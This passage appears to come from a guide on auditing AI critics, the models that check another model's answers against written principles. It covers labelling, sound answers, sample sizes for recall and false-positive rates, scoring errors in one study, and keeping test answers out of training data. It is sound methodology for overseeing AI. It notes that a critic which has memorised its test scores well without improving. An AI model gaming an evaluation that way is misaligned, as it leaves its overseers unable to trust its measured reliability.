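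1. **Collect the model's own answers.** Han stresses that the test must use errors made by the model under review, because a checker can be excellent on other errors and still miss these. Where real violations are too rare, the developer can plant some, as Song did, and report the results separately.
2. **Label each answer against each principle.** For every violation, people record its location, type and severity, and what a compliant answer would say. A second person labels the same answers independently. The two then settle their disagreements or rewrite the principle if it is ambiguous.
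3. **Include sound answers.** Peng and colleagues treat satisfied and violated requirements as equally important, because a critic that rejects everything has perfect recall. Some sound answers should look suspicious, such as a chemistry lesson that discusses poisons safely.
4. **Run the critic as it will run in use.** If it will review answers in the same conversation, the test should do so too. The developer runs it at least twice on each answer. Two verdicts per faulty answer are enough to estimate the correlation in Han's formula, and so to predict whether another run would help.
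5. **Compare it with an outside checker on the same answers.** The developer counts how far their misses overlap, then lets the model revise and counts the answers it repairs and spoils.

The sample used to test a critic has to be large enough to support the decision. If a critic catches 80 of 100 violations, its true recall is probably between 71 and 87 percent. If it catches 16 of 20, the range is 58 to 92 percent, which is too wide to support most decisions. Measuring a low false-positive rate takes an even larger sample. To be fairly confident that a critic wrongly flags fewer than one sound answer in 1,000, a developer would have to see no false alarms in about 3,000 sound answers.

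The labels and the records need checking as well. Song's program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the fault. It also counted a real fault as a false alarm if it wasn't one of the planted ones. Fourteen of Song's review sessions crashed or returned unreadable output, and the first analysis counted them as reviews that found nothing. A developer should check a sample of the matches by hand and keep the raw output so that someone else can repeat the scoring.

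The developer should repeat the audit after every model change and add examples when a principle changes. The developer should also keep the test answers out of the training data, because a critic that has learned them will score well without getting better at finding violations.
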